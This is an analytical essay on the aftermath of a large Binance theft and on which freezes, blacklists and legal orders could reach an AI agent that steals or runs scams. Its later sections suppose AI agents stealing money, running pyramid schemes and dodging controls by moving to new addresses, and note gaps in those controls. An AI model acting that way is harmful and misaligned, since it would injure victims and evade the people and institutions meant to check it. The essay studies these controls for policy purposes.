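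Little of the frozen money has been returned so far, as far as outsiders can tell. Binance replaced its customers' coins from its own funds by 13 November. On 12 November, the US Justice Department said it had court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen money, according to The Block's *DOJ moves to seize $1.2 billion from Binance hack* (2026). Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026) explains that a judge would typically still have to decide who has a legitimate claim to the money.

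### Aave's emergency freeze

The thieves borrowed 19,762 ether, worth about $45 million, from Aave against 60 million USDT, according to iProUP. Aave's guardian acted 46 minutes later.

The guardian had good reason to worry about Aave's lenders. The thieves had no incentive to repay, so the lenders depended on the collateral, which would have stopped covering the debt if ether had risen by about a third. Ether fell instead, and at the early December price of about $1,580, the same debt would be worth only $31 million. Marc Zeller of the Aave Chan Initiative, a group active in Aave's governance, called the amount manageable.

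Aave blocked new deposits and loans in its main Ethereum market and froze all its other markets except Horizon. The frozen markets included those on Avalanche, where the thieves had about 1.81 million AVAX, that chain's own coin, which they could have used as collateral for more loans. Kamino, a lending protocol on Solana, temporarily stopped loans in its SOL and bitcoin markets.

Other users could still repay and withdraw, but a borrower close to liquidation could not add collateral, on a night when ether briefly traded above $3,000 on some decentralised exchanges and near $2,300 elsewhere. Some people also had legitimate reasons to borrow. Annanay Kapila, who runs a derivatives exchange, borrowed ether on Aave and sold it where the thieves' buying had pushed up the price, making 25% in five minutes. Trades like this bring prices back into line, but a market-wide freeze stops them along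 with the thieves' loans.

The disruption continued after Aave reopened its V3 and V4 markets. Aave temporarily stopped accepting nine assets as collateral, including USDT, 蕃新聞 reported. USDT holders who had nothing to do with the theft could no longer borrow against it on Aave.

The $45 million loan was less than 1% of the stolen money, so stopping further loans probably did more to protect Aave's lenders than to slow the thieves. No one can know how much more the thieves would have borrowed. But the Kelp DAO thief had borrowed more than four times as much from Aave before the guardian acted, so the October freeze may have prevented a much larger loss.

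### Arbitrum's Security Council

Arbitrum is a blockchain that relies on Ethereum for its security, and its Security Council can change the blockchain in an emergency. On the day of the theft, the council froze 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token, at the thieves' address. No company could have frozen that ether. It was worth about $19 million, at about $2,300 per ether, or 0.3% of the stolen money.

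Releasing the money takes much longer. Binance asked for it on 5 November. By 2 December, votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB, above the required minimum of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December, followed by a delay of at least 18 days. Binance therefore can't get the money before 22 December, almost eight weeks after the freeze.

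The thieves still hold the key to the address, so the plan is to add a transfer function to one of Arbitrum's contracts on Ethereum, move the money, and then remove the function. The transfer must comply with any legal restraints. Binance would also have to indemnify the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and the developer Offchain Labs, which suggests they worry about being sued over the transfer.

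Letting the council freeze money but not hand it out seems sensible, because the council can act within hours while token holders have weeks to object before anyone gets the money. But the wait is expensive when prices fall. The frozen ether had lost about 30% of its value by early December, and Binance had already replaced its customers' coins. An ordinary user whose money the council froze by mistake would find it much harder than Binance did to get holders of 150 million tokens to vote.

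### The FBI's address list and THORChain's answer

On 31 October the FBI published 608 Ethereum addresses, 19 bitcoin addresses and one Solana address that it linked to the theft. It asked companies and operators, including node services and services that swap one asset for another, to block transactions tied to the theft. The FBI (2025) had made a similar request after the Bybit theft. Neither request named Ethereum's validators or block builders, which could also have refused the transactions.

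In a new step, the FBI singled out the operators of THORChain, a network of about 100 nodes through which users swap coins between blockchains. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told Howcroft that this was "pretty extraordinary" (*North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*).

The FBI had asked THORChain's operators to block transactions. Chad Barraford, THORChain's technical co-founder, replied the same evening that the operators had no information that wasn't already public, which he described as ideal for investigators because they wouldn't need subpoenas. He didn't say whether the operators would block the transactions. THORChain states on its website that it does not censor transactions. In September it had turned down a similar request from the exchange Bitget and compared itself to Bitcoin and Ethereum, according to CryptoPotato's *Binance Hackers Have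 Moved $600M Through THORChain*.

THORChain stopped the thieves for a while, but by accident. Earlier that Saturday, Ethereum had replaced some of its latest blocks, which caused THORChain to refund a deposit of 10 ether twice and triggered an emergency pause for all users. On Sunday afternoon, trading was still halted on 10 of the 13 blockchains that THORChain connects. So the network can stop trading quickly when its own money is at risk. Blocking only the listed addresses would be a different task, and the thieves could have switched to new ones. But the operators evidently didn't consider the $6.3 billion theft a reason to keep the pause in place.

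Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than $600 million of the stolen money had passed through THORChain by 26 November. Elliptic cautioned that this total may count some money more than once. TRM Labs estimated that the network had earned as much as $1 million in fees from these transfers.

Barraford defended THORChain in a video that day. He said that 98% of its trading served people's own financial freedom, and that closing it would hurt them and barely inconvenience criminals, who would go elsewhere. The $600 million would be 2% of trading only if THORChain had handled $30 billion in those four weeks, so he was probably talking about a much longer period. His point that criminals would go elsewhere is stronger, because other services were also processing the stolen money. But it is a reason not to close THORChain, and the FBI had asked for much less than that. Another co-founder,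 who posts as "JP Thor", wrote that it isn't laundering if people can track where the money went. Tracing helps investigators, but it isn't enough for Binance to recover the money.

Services that were willing to screen also had problems. Symbiosis, another swap service, said it had built its screening for normal flows and that the screening had gaps when thieves moved quickly. It was closing those gaps as it went.

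The FBI's list covered the stolen money unevenly. It contained no addresses on Tron, where the thieves had taken about $628 million. By 6 November they had used more than 20,000 wallets, over 30 times as many as the FBI had listed. Only 19 of the listed addresses were for bitcoin, but they held 18,270 bitcoin, nearly a quarter of the stolen value. Nobody could freeze those coins. The one Solana address on the list was used to move about $46 million worth of SOL in one hour the morning after the FBI listed it.

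Listing addresses may help more at the last stage, when thieves try to turn crypto into bank money. On 6 November, Elliptic thought the thieves had cashed out only a negligible amount. Two weeks later it still found little evidence of cashing out, and about $2.35 billion remained in linked wallets, according to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*. The FBI doesn't deserve all the credit, because tracing companies had been labelling the thieves' addresses since the first night. Redbord expects the laundering to take months or even years.

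### How far the case applies to an AI agent

The timing probably applies directly to AI agents. The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes, and the large freezes came about 40 minutes after the main Ethereum transfer. Much of the laundering was already automated. Elliptic found that one of the thieves' main wallets made payments in each of 31 consecutive hours, whereas the laundering after the Bybit theft had followed human working hours. The Binance thieves' scripts repeated the same amounts and routes. An AI agent could work just as continuously and also change its plans when a service refused it, which would make the first hour even more important.

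The difference between types of asset should also apply to agents, since Circle's contract works the same way whoever holds the key. Agents mostly use USDC, so issuers can freeze a larger share of a typical agent's money than they could of these thieves' money.

These controls would also have side effects if they were used against AI agents. If Aave froze its markets to stop one agent, it would also shut out other users, including well-behaved agents. Binance stopped withdrawals during its investigation and lifted the last restrictions on 27 November, so a trading agent with an account there could have waited four weeks for some of its coins.

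It would be much harder to respond as quickly to an AI agent running a scam. The money stolen from Binance started in wallets known to belong to the exchange, so investigators could follow it from the first transaction and soon had no doubt that a crime had taken place. A scam agent would collect many small payments from people who may not realise for weeks that they are victims, so nobody would know which of its addresses to watch or when to start.

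Binance also had a war room of about 100 people, the attention of several tracing companies and enough money to cover the whole loss. Circle did not freeze the coins stolen from Drift, a much smaller victim. Victims of an agent that had stolen a few thousand dollars could expect even less help and would probably have to go to the police. Thanatus Kangruambutr, a Thai police investigator, told The National that the money is often gone by the time the police finish the paperwork.

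The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within two days, which made it easier for companies to refuse the money, because helping the country's weapons programme carries obvious risks. Nobody is likely to identify an unknown agent's operator so quickly, or even to establish that the thief was an agent.

An agent may also need much less from its stolen money than the hackers do. North Korea wants money it can spend outside crypto, so its hackers have to get past exchanges and brokers that know about the theft. An agent that pays for computing in crypto can skip that step. If it stole $10,000 and issuers froze 44%, the remaining $5,600 would cover 140 days of computing at $40 a day.

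## Who can be legally compelled to blacklist or refuse

Most of the freezes after the Binance theft appear to have been voluntary. If an AI agent steals a few thousand dollars, its victims can't count on that kind of cooperation, so they may need someone who is legally obliged to act.

In the United States, the obligation to blacklist an address or refuse a transaction usually comes from sanctions law, the Bank Secrecy Act or a court order. Sanctions law forbids every US person and company from providing services to anyone OFAC has blocked or dealing in their property. The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires financial institutions to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Courts can issue warrants to seize coins and injunctions that forbid people from moving them.

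| Who | What US law requires in December 2026 | What authorities or victims can only request | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Obey sanctions and court orders | A freeze before any order exists | Whether victims can sue an issuer that waits |
| Exchange that holds customers' coins | Obey sanctions and court orders; identify customers; report suspicious activity | Refusing coins from addresses that no sanction or order covers | How the new stablecoin law will apply to exchanges |
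| Operator of a trading website | Obey sanctions and court orders | Wider screening | Whether a site that never holds coins can be a money transmitter |
| Developer | Avoid knowingly helping launderers or people under sanctions | Adding a blacklist to software | When maintaining software becomes a crime |
| Builder or relay | Obey sanctions | Filtering other addresses | Whether handling a transaction is a service to its sender |
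| Validator | Obey sanctions | Filtering other addresses | The same, and whether a vote for a block counts |

### Stablecoin issuers

A US stablecoin issuer already has to freeze coins that belong to people under sanctions and obey seizure warrants. From 18 January 2027, the GENIUS Act, a federal stablecoin law signed in July 2025, will also require it to have the technology to do so.

The GENIUS Act requires a stablecoin issuer to have the means and procedures to block, freeze and reject transactions that break federal or state law. The issuer must also be able to comply, and must comply, with any "lawful order" to seize, freeze or burn its coins or to prevent their transfer. Under the Act's definition, a court or an authorised agency must issue the order under federal law, the order must be open to review or appeal, and it must identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity.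 It doesn't have to identify their owner, so it can cover coins held by an AI agent with no known owner.

Two Treasury offices, OFAC and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), proposed detailed rules for these duties on 8 April 2026, according to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). FinCEN administers the Bank Secrecy Act. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), the proposal, applies both duties to transfers between third parties, in which the issuer takes part only through its smart contract. Most of an agent's payments are of this kind. The proposal also treats a blockchain address as an account, so an order can simply list addresses.

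An issuer would not have to judge for itself whether a transaction is illegal, and could leave an address unfrozen if no law or order required a freeze. Sanctions are stricter, because an issuer can owe a civil penalty for handling a blocked person's coins even if it had no reason to know whose they were.

Circle might have trouble meeting the duty to burn, because its contract can't destroy a thief's coins. FinCEN and OFAC note that federal courts regularly order issuers to burn coins and reissue the same amount to a government-controlled wallet, and the agencies expect issuers to be able to comply. But they also accept several ways of permanently removing a coin from circulation, so Circle's arrangement with prosecutors to leave the old coins frozen and issue new ones might be enough.

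The proposed rules would require much less of issuers in finding suspicious agents. FinCEN considered making issuers report suspicious transfers between parties who aren't their customers, but decided that this would require global monitoring and produce many uninformative reports. A separate proposal would limit identity checks to an issuer's direct customers (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). An agent that buys its USDC on a decentralised exchange isn't Circle's customer, so Circle would not have to find out who runs it.

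An issuer that voluntarily reports a suspicious agent to FinCEN would be protected from lawsuits over the report. That protection doesn't cover freezing the agent's coins. Circle has asked for protection that does.

These details could still change. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its final rule in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking (National Law Review, *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule, Establishing a Federal Framework*). The Treasury sent its anti-money-laundering rule to the White House for final approval in November (Keely, 2026, *FDIC, Treasury Send Stablecoin Rules For White House OK*).

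Tether, which issues USDT, is based in El Salvador, so it falls under the Act's provisions for foreign issuers. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) describes how such issuers can register. Under the Act, US exchanges may not offer a foreign stablecoin unless its issuer can obey lawful orders and does so. A foreign issuer that ignored a US order to freeze an agent's coins would therefore risk losing access to the US market.

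### Lawsuits over freezing too late or too early

An issuer can be sued whether or not it freezes funds. In April 2026, investors who lost money in the Drift theft sued Circle in a federal court in Massachusetts. They alleged that Circle was negligent and aided the theft by not freezing the stolen USDC.

The investors have a hard case because US law rarely requires a company to protect strangers from a thief. The Treasury's proposal doesn't help them, since it says an issuer without a legal obligation to freeze need not do so. Their best argument is probably that Circle is more than a bystander, because it controls the contract that moved the stolen coins and reserves the right to block addresses at its own discretion.

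In April 2025, Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company, sued Tether in New York for freezing about $44.7 million in USDT after a request from Bulgarian police. Riverstone argued that the police should have gone through the formal process for international legal assistance, and that Tether should not have acted until they had.

If both suits succeeded, an issuer would have to freeze coins quickly enough to satisfy victims, but only after obtaining paperwork that takes days or weeks. A legal safe harbour for short freezes would resolve this better than either lawsuit. For example, the issuer could hold an agent's coins for a few days and would have to release them unless a court extended the freeze. The owner of a harmless agent would also know by what date to expect the money back.

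### Exchanges and trading websites

An exchange that holds customers' coins counts as a money services business under the Bank Secrecy Act. It must register with FinCEN, identify customers and report suspicious activity. If a court orders it to hand over the coins in an agent's account, it can do so without changing any smart contract, because it holds the keys.

Foreign exchanges are harder to compel, but the US government can cut them off from companies it regulates. On 6 November 2026, FinCEN announced an order prohibiting US financial institutions from processing fund transfers involving the exchange MEXC. Friling Law's *Weekly Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that FinCEN attributed at least $16 billion in illicit transactions to MEXC. Such an order would hurt an agent with an account there, even if nobody had investigated that agent.

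The GENIUS Act will also bar exchanges from dealing in non-compliant stablecoins from 18 July 2028, and some limits on foreign stablecoins will apply from January 2027 (Legal 500, *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers*, 2026). In August, the Treasury proposed extending liability under the Act to exchanges, which raised new questions about coins issued abroad (Sanneh, *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*, 2026).

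The operator of a website for a decentralised exchange doesn't hold its users' coins, so it has a good argument that it isn't a financial institution. In 2025 Congress also repealed a tax rule that would have made such operators report users' trades. Sanctions still apply, so the owner of a website or wallet app can be liable for serving a blocked person without controlling that person's money. In December 2025 the wallet company Exodus, which doesn't hold its users' keys, agreed to pay OFAC about $3.1 million over services to users in Iran.

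Even if an agent is dangerous, Uniswap Labs can choose whether to block it unless a sanction or court order covers the agent or its owner.

### Tornado Cash and contracts that nobody owns

OFAC tested how far sanctions reach into a blockchain when it listed Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. Users deposit a fixed amount of a coin into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a different address, using a cryptographic proof that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. OFAC said people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group.

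The listing named Tornado Cash as an organisation and included the addresses of its smart contracts. US persons could no longer legally use those contracts, and some block producers began leaving out transactions that involved them.

Six users sued the Treasury with funding from Coinbase. A federal judge in Texas ruled against them in 2023, but the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in November 2024 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*.

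The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The court reasoned that property, in its ordinary meaning, has to be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep others from using it.

In 2020, the developers permanently gave up control of the contracts in dispute through a procedure involving more than 1,000 volunteers. After that, nobody could change the code, remove it or stop anyone from using it, including North Korean hackers. The court concluded that nobody owned the contracts and that they weren't property.

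The Treasury also argued that the code counted as property because OFAC's regulations define property to include contracts and services. The court replied that a legal contract needs at least two parties, and that there was no one behind the code to make an agreement. It also rejected the idea that the code was a service, calling it a tool that people might use when performing one. The judges acknowledged that criminals' use of such software is a real problem, but left it to Congress to update the law.

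The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The following month, the Texas judge ruled the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Roman Semenov, one of the founders, stayed on the list because OFAC can sanction him as a person regardless of how the law classifies his software.

If an AI agent deploys a pyramid scheme as a contract that nobody can change, OFAC could not block that contract as property under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. If the contract has a kill switch, somebody can control it, so the ruling would not protect it in the same way. The kill switch that Marino and Juels recommend for safety would therefore also make the contract easier to sanction.

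The agent's ether and USDC would very likely count as property even if the software that holds the key does not, because they can be owned and whoever holds the key can keep others from spending them. The decision also binds only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a court elsewhere could rule differently on the contract.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

The government can prosecute the people who made a piece of software even if it can't sanction the software itself. In August 2023, federal prosecutors in New York charged Semenov and another Tornado Cash founder, Roman Storm, with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and operate an unlicensed money transmitting business.

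At Storm's trial in 2025, prosecutors presented Tornado Cash as a business whose founders ran a website for it, made money from it and knew criminals used it. The defence replied that Storm had written privacy software and could not stop anyone from using the contracts. On 6 August the jury convicted him on the money transmitting charge, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the other two charges.

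The conviction matters to developers because Storm never held users' coins. Before the trial, the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, had ruled that the criminal law on money transmission can apply to people who don't control the money. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not bring new charges of this type over truly decentralised software whose developers have no custody or control of users' assets. This policy did not end Storm's case, and a later administration could reverse it.

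Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction. In March 2026, prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges. They gained another precedent to cite against Storm on 25 September, when the appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixing service Bitcoin Fog. *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026) reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the service reliable enough and his conduct sufficiently connected to Washington.

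Sterlingov's service took custody of its users' bitcoin, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a developer without custody is a money transmitter. The ruling may matter more for tracing an AI agent to its operator, because it shows that prosecutors can win with blockchain evidence even when a defendant denies running the service.

Judges have been more lenient towards developers whose role ended with general-purpose code. Failla dismissed a lawsuit by investors who wanted Uniswap Labs to cover their losses on scam tokens that strangers had sold on its exchange, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in 2025. A developer who publishes a toolkit for trading agents looks more like Uniswap Labs than someone who keeps running an agent after learning that it launders money. That person looks more like Storm, and is possibly in a weaker legal position than he was, since they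 may also hold the agent's keys.

Ordering developers to write a blacklist goes a step further. US courts can order third parties to give reasonable help in carrying out a warrant. In 2016, the FBI tried to use this power to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, but Apple fought the order and the FBI dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. Even if a court compelled Ethereum's US developers to write the code, validators could decline to install it.

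### Builders, relays and validators

FinCEN's 2013 guidance on virtual currency distinguishes users, who obtain it to buy things for themselves, from exchangers and administrators. Exchangers and administrators that accept virtual currency from one person and transmit it to another are money transmitters, so they must register and identify their customers. Users are not money transmitters, and in 2014 FinCEN added that people who mine bitcoin for their own purposes count as users.

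A validator that stakes its own ether is in much the same position as that miner. Validators process other people's payments, but they never receive the coins and can't redirect them. FinCEN's regulations also exempt businesses that only provide communication or network access to money transmitters. Validators and builders therefore have a strong argument that they don't have to identify the people whose transactions they include.

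The same guidance applies to agents. An agent that trades its owner's money is acting for a user, but one that takes coins from strangers and forwards them may be transmitting money. In 2019 FinCEN wrote that when a decentralised application transmits money, the duties of a money transmitter can fall on the application, its owners or operators, or both. Software can hardly register with FinCEN, so in practice the agency would look for the owners or operators.

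An exemption from money transmission rules doesn't exempt a validator from sanctions. OFAC's 2021 guidance for the virtual currency industry names miners among those who must comply. The argument for liability is that a validator who puts a blocked person's transaction in a block provides that person with a useful service, often for a fee. Part of the fee goes to whoever produces the block, so a builder may be accepting a blocked person's ether. Screening the signer's address also takes little effort, as the relays that do it have shown.

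In 2022 the investment firm Paradigm argued that validators and builders don't violate sanctions by recording a transaction in a block, comparing them to the internet infrastructure that carries messages without inspecting them. A second, practical objection to liability is that a validator can't freeze coins the way a bank freezes the money in a blocked payment. If a validator rejects a transaction, the sender still controls the coins, and another validator will probably include the transaction a few seconds later.

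One weakness in the comparison with the internet is that the 1977 law exempts personal communications from sanctions only if they don't transfer anything of value, and most blockchain transactions do. *Van Loon* helps validators less than it may seem to, because its reasoning depended on nobody being able to control the contracts, but builders control what goes into their blocks.

Builders seem to run the greatest legal risk because they select transactions and collect the fees, while validators that only vote for someone else's block run the least. OFAC does not appear to have penalised anyone in either group for handling a transaction, and the FBI did not name either group when it asked companies to refuse money stolen from Binance. Inclusion lists would complicate the question by requiring blocks to include certain transactions.

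In the GENIUS Act, Congress placed duties on "digital asset service providers" but excluded people who validate transactions or operate a distributed ledger from the definition. The House passed a broader bill, the CLARITY Act, in July 2025. That version would have exempted validating, relaying and sequencing transactions from much of securities and commodities law. It would also have protected developers and service providers who don't control users' money from being treated as money transmitters, but neither protection covered sanctions.

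The Senate failed to advance the bill on 15 September 2026. Legal 500's *Blockchain And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026) expects the bill will generally have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January.

Even a clear duty would achieve little if it covered only US companies. Suppose a court ordered Coinbase, which accounts for about 12% of staked ether, to keep an agent's transactions out of its blocks. If everyone else included them, the agent's average wait would rise from 12 seconds to just under 14.

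### Whom an order would name

Sanctions attach to people, organisations and their property, so the law's reach over an agent depends partly on who owns it.

| Legal tool | Known owner | Unknown owner | No owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions listing | Names the owner and can list the agent's addresses | Possible if evidence points to a foreign person or group | Doubtful |
| Forfeiture suit | Names the coins; the owner may contest it | Names the coins | Names the coins; probably nobody contests it |
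| Injunction | Names the owner | Names "persons unknown" | Has nobody to obey it, but may bind companies that know of it |

An agent with a known owner raises no unusual legal issues. OFAC could list the agent's address when it sanctions the owner, as it listed digital currency addresses for some of the eight Canadian money services businesses it sanctioned in November 2026. OFAC would need a foreign interest in the property, so it could not normally sanction an American whose agent runs a purely domestic scam. Prosecutors would ask for a warrant instead.

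If the owner is unknown, the government can file a civil forfeiture case against the property itself, and it has to show that the property is connected to a crime. FinCEN and OFAC cite *United States v. Approximately 225,364,961 USDT*, a suit over the proceeds of investment fraud. Anyone who claims the coins can contest the case.

An ownerless agent could not easily contest a lawsuit to seize its coins, because courts let only people and organisations make claims. In one case, over more than $5.5 million in stablecoins, prosecutors sued in November 2024 and won a default judgment in February 2026. An ownerless agent would probably lose its coins the same way, although they would have to stay frozen for more than a year. A judgment over ether would be of little use unless somebody could obtain the private key.

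Most agents without an owner probably still hold money that belongs to someone. If an agent's operator dies, the operator's heirs inherit the coins, and if the agent stole the coins, the victims have a claim to them. US law has no established answer for an agent that nobody controls and that has earned its money honestly, perhaps by selling a service. There would be no foreign owner to justify sanctions and no crime to justify forfeiture.

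A court might also decide that a project has owners even if the project claims to have none. In 2023 a federal judge in California entered a default judgment against Ooki DAO, an organisation that ran a trading application through votes by token holders. The regulator that sued had served its papers through a chat box on the website and a post in an online forum. The judge treated the token holders as an association that could be sued. Some agents also have tokens, and holders who vote on what the agent does could face a similar claim.

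### Binance's order against people it could not name

Private victims can also get a freezing order against someone they can't identify. In November 2026, Binance obtained one from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone that applies English common law. Justice William Stone froze up to $6.5 billion in assets belonging to unidentified thieves, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi court grants Binance $6.5-billion freezing order to recover stolen assets* (2026).

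Binance asked for several kinds of order, each with a different effect. A freezing injunction forbids the thieves to move their assets, up to the stated value, whether or not they were stolen. A proprietary injunction protects specific coins that Binance says it owns, even if they have passed to someone else. A delivery-up order requires whoever has the coins to hand them over. ITWeb's *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* reports that the court also made proprietary orders against named parties that hold frozen coins, although Binance doesn't accuse them of wrongdoing.

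Binance may serve the papers through the blockchain. In an earlier English case, the claimant did this by sending the wallets involved a token that linked to the court documents. Exchanges and issuers will also be notified of a continuously updated list of addresses, which began with about 26,000.

The list is roughly 40 times as long as the FBI's. It addresses a weakness of ordinary orders, which go out of date when the coins move. The same approach would suit an AI agent that keeps opening new addresses. The claimant would not have to prove who runs the agent, or even that it is an agent. Unlike a human thief, the agent might have no fear of prison and might ignore the injunction, but companies that hold its coins would have a reason to comply.

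Binance says some of its partners need formal legal authority before they can release frozen coins. Providing that authority may be the order's main use, because the order came about three weeks after the theft, and Tether and Circle had frozen most of the stablecoins within an hour.

An Abu Dhabi order doesn't automatically bind companies elsewhere. It would not be a "lawful order" under the GENIUS Act, which covers orders under US federal law, and English-style orders usually exempt third parties abroad until a local court recognises the order. A list that changes constantly also needs a quick way to remove addresses added by mistake, since an innocent merchant could be added without having been in court. The victims of a small scam could hardly afford the lawyers and tracing experts that Binance can.

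### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) regulates issuers and exchanges much as US law does, but it is clearer about validators. Its recitals state that transfer services do not include validators, nodes or miners that merely help confirm a transaction. MiCA also doesn't cover fully decentralised services with no intermediary. EU sanctions still apply to everyone in the EU, but people are generally not liable if they neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaking them. An EU validator that unknowingly included a blocked agent's transaction would therefore have a defence that US civil sanctions law doesn't offer.

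European developers may have less protection. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, the third founder of Tornado Cash, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. The court held him responsible for how the software worked, including its lack of any means to stop abuse. Pertsev appealed. On this reasoning, someone who deliberately released an agent that nobody could shut down might be responsible for its crimes, whereas in *Van Loon* the lack of control defeated the sanctions.

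Since 2022, the UK has been able to impose civil penalties on people who broke sanctions unknowingly, so British validators face the same uncertainty as American ones. The UK is a favourable place for victims to sue because its courts have granted injunctions over crypto against unidentified people since 2019, and a 2025 law confirms that digital assets can be property. Police can also ask a court to freeze a wallet held with a crypto company that has a UK connection.

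The company Tulip Trading said that hackers had deprived it of the keys to its bitcoin, and that Bitcoin's developers had a duty to write code restoring its access. In 2023, an English appeals court ruled that this argument was strong enough for a trial, which could have led to an order to change the blockchain. Tulip dropped the case after another court found that the man behind it, Craig Wright, had lied about inventing Bitcoin, so no judge decided whether developers owe such a duty.

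## The neutrality objections and the replies to them

US law leaves open whether validators must refuse transactions from a sanctioned address. Many people who build or study blockchains think validators shouldn't refuse them, whatever the courts decide. They want the base layer (the node software and the builders, relays and validators that put transactions into blocks) to treat all valid transactions alike. On this view, validators should include a dangerous AI agent's transactions like any others and leave it to others to stop the agent.

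### Where the idea comes from

The neutrality argument began with internet carriers. In *Network Neutrality, Broadband Discrimination* (2003), Tim Wu examined the terms of the ten largest US cable operators and the six largest providers of internet access over phone lines. All the cable operators and most of the phone-line providers restricted commercial use of home connections. Some had banned Wi-Fi equipment or virtual private networks, which people use to connect securely to their office. When one customer wanted to use a virtual private network, Comcast told them to buy a package for $95 a month.

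Wu, a law professor, wanted to protect innovation. He thought carriers should let users decide how to use a network, because nobody can predict which uses will turn out to be valuable. But his model law has broad exceptions. It would let a carrier restrict a connection in order to comply with a law, warrant or court order, to stop attacks on other users, or to prevent unauthorised access to computers. If an agent was breaking into other people's machines, a carrier could cut it off without violating neutrality as Wu defined it.

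Buterin (2020), a co-founder of Ethereum, developed a more general version for any system that makes important decisions by rule, such as an auction, an election or a blockchain. In *Credible Neutrality*, he calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see from its design that it doesn't discriminate for or against specific people. The rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" is credibly neutral, but giving Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not, even if Bob deserves them.

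He gives four rules for building such a mechanism:

- Don't write specific people or outcomes into it.
- Make the code open and let the public verify that it runs correctly.
- Keep it simple, because complicated rules can hide favours.
- Don't change it often, because each change is a chance to reward friends and punish enemies.

A blacklist breaks the first rule by definition. It also has to break the fourth, since an agent can keep moving to new addresses and the list must be updated each time. Sui's blacklist also broke the second rule, because each validator kept its copy in a private file.

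Buterin would accept a less neutral mechanism for a problem that has no neutral solution, if it came with safeguards such as a time limit or a way for users to leave. He calls the view that people should never use such mechanisms "neutrality maximalism" and considers it a fallacy, because it leaves those problems unsolved. A blacklist whose entries expired unless validators renewed them would fit his advice, but Osmosis froze 64 accounts with no end date.

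Five weeks after OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, the investment firm Paradigm applied the idea of neutrality to validators in *Base Layer Neutrality*, a paper it drafted with the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group. The paper compares the base layer to the telephone network and the internet's basic protocols. Paradigm thinks validators should no more be expected to filter the transactions of people under sanctions than a telephone exchange is expected to disconnect their calls. Paradigm invests in crypto companies, so it would benefit if regulators agreed. Paradigm (2025) still lists openness and neutrality among its aims for crypto policy.

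### Is a validator like an internet carrier?

The comparison is good in two respects. Ethereum's base layer, like an internet connection, carries whatever its users send, including kinds of transactions its designers had not thought of. In both cases, whoever carries the traffic can also refuse it. Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Decentralised law enforcement*, describe Ethereum's consensus layer as a gatekeeper for this reason. A builder that refused every transaction from an unfamiliar kind of contract could do the same damage as a carrier that banned virtual private networks.

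But carriers in Wu's sense don't auction the order in which they deliver packets, whereas builders earn money by choosing and ordering transactions. De Filippi and Mannan (2022), in *Tornado Cash*, acknowledge that network neutrality is meant to prevent paid priority, and that blockchains need paid priority because fees reward the people who produce blocks. They therefore define blockchain neutrality more narrowly, so that validators may favour transactions that pay more but must otherwise apply the protocol's rules equally, whoever the sender or recipient is.

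Ethereum users also have more carriers available to them than a household with one broadband provider, which has no alternative if the provider blocks an application. Ethereum chooses a new validator every 12 seconds, so a sender refused by one will soon reach another. Discrimination by a single validator is therefore less harmful than discrimination by a broadband provider, but also less effective against an agent.

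The biggest difference between validators and internet providers is finality. An internet provider may carry a message that asks a bank to make a payment, but the bank makes the payment and can often reverse it. When a validator includes a payment in a block, the coins change hands, and nobody can normally take them back. Paradigm replies that validators only record the order of data and never control anyone's property. That is a fair description of one validator, which can't stop a payment on its own, but a majority can stop a payment by voting against every block that contains it.

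Refusing a transaction can do irreversible damage, since a borrower who can't repay in time may lose collateral for good. This weakens the argument from finality, which favours refusing suspicious transactions before investigating them because a sender can resubmit a refused transaction but a victim can't undo a theft.

Even if the base layer were exactly like a carrier, the comparison would not fully support Paradigm's position, because Wu's exceptions would let a carrier obey a legal order, and Paradigm is mainly concerned with such orders. The stronger argument for a neutral base layer has to be based on what would happen if validators started filtering transactions.

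### Lists that grow and lists from abroad

Critics of blacklists fear that a tool built for one target will soon be used against others. Writing the software is the hard part, and after that, adding a target takes only another entry. A list made for agents that steal could later include agents without a licence, then privacy software, then the people who use it. De Filippi and Mannan add that if criminal use is enough to justify banning a tool, North Korean hackers can get almost any privacy technology banned just by using it.

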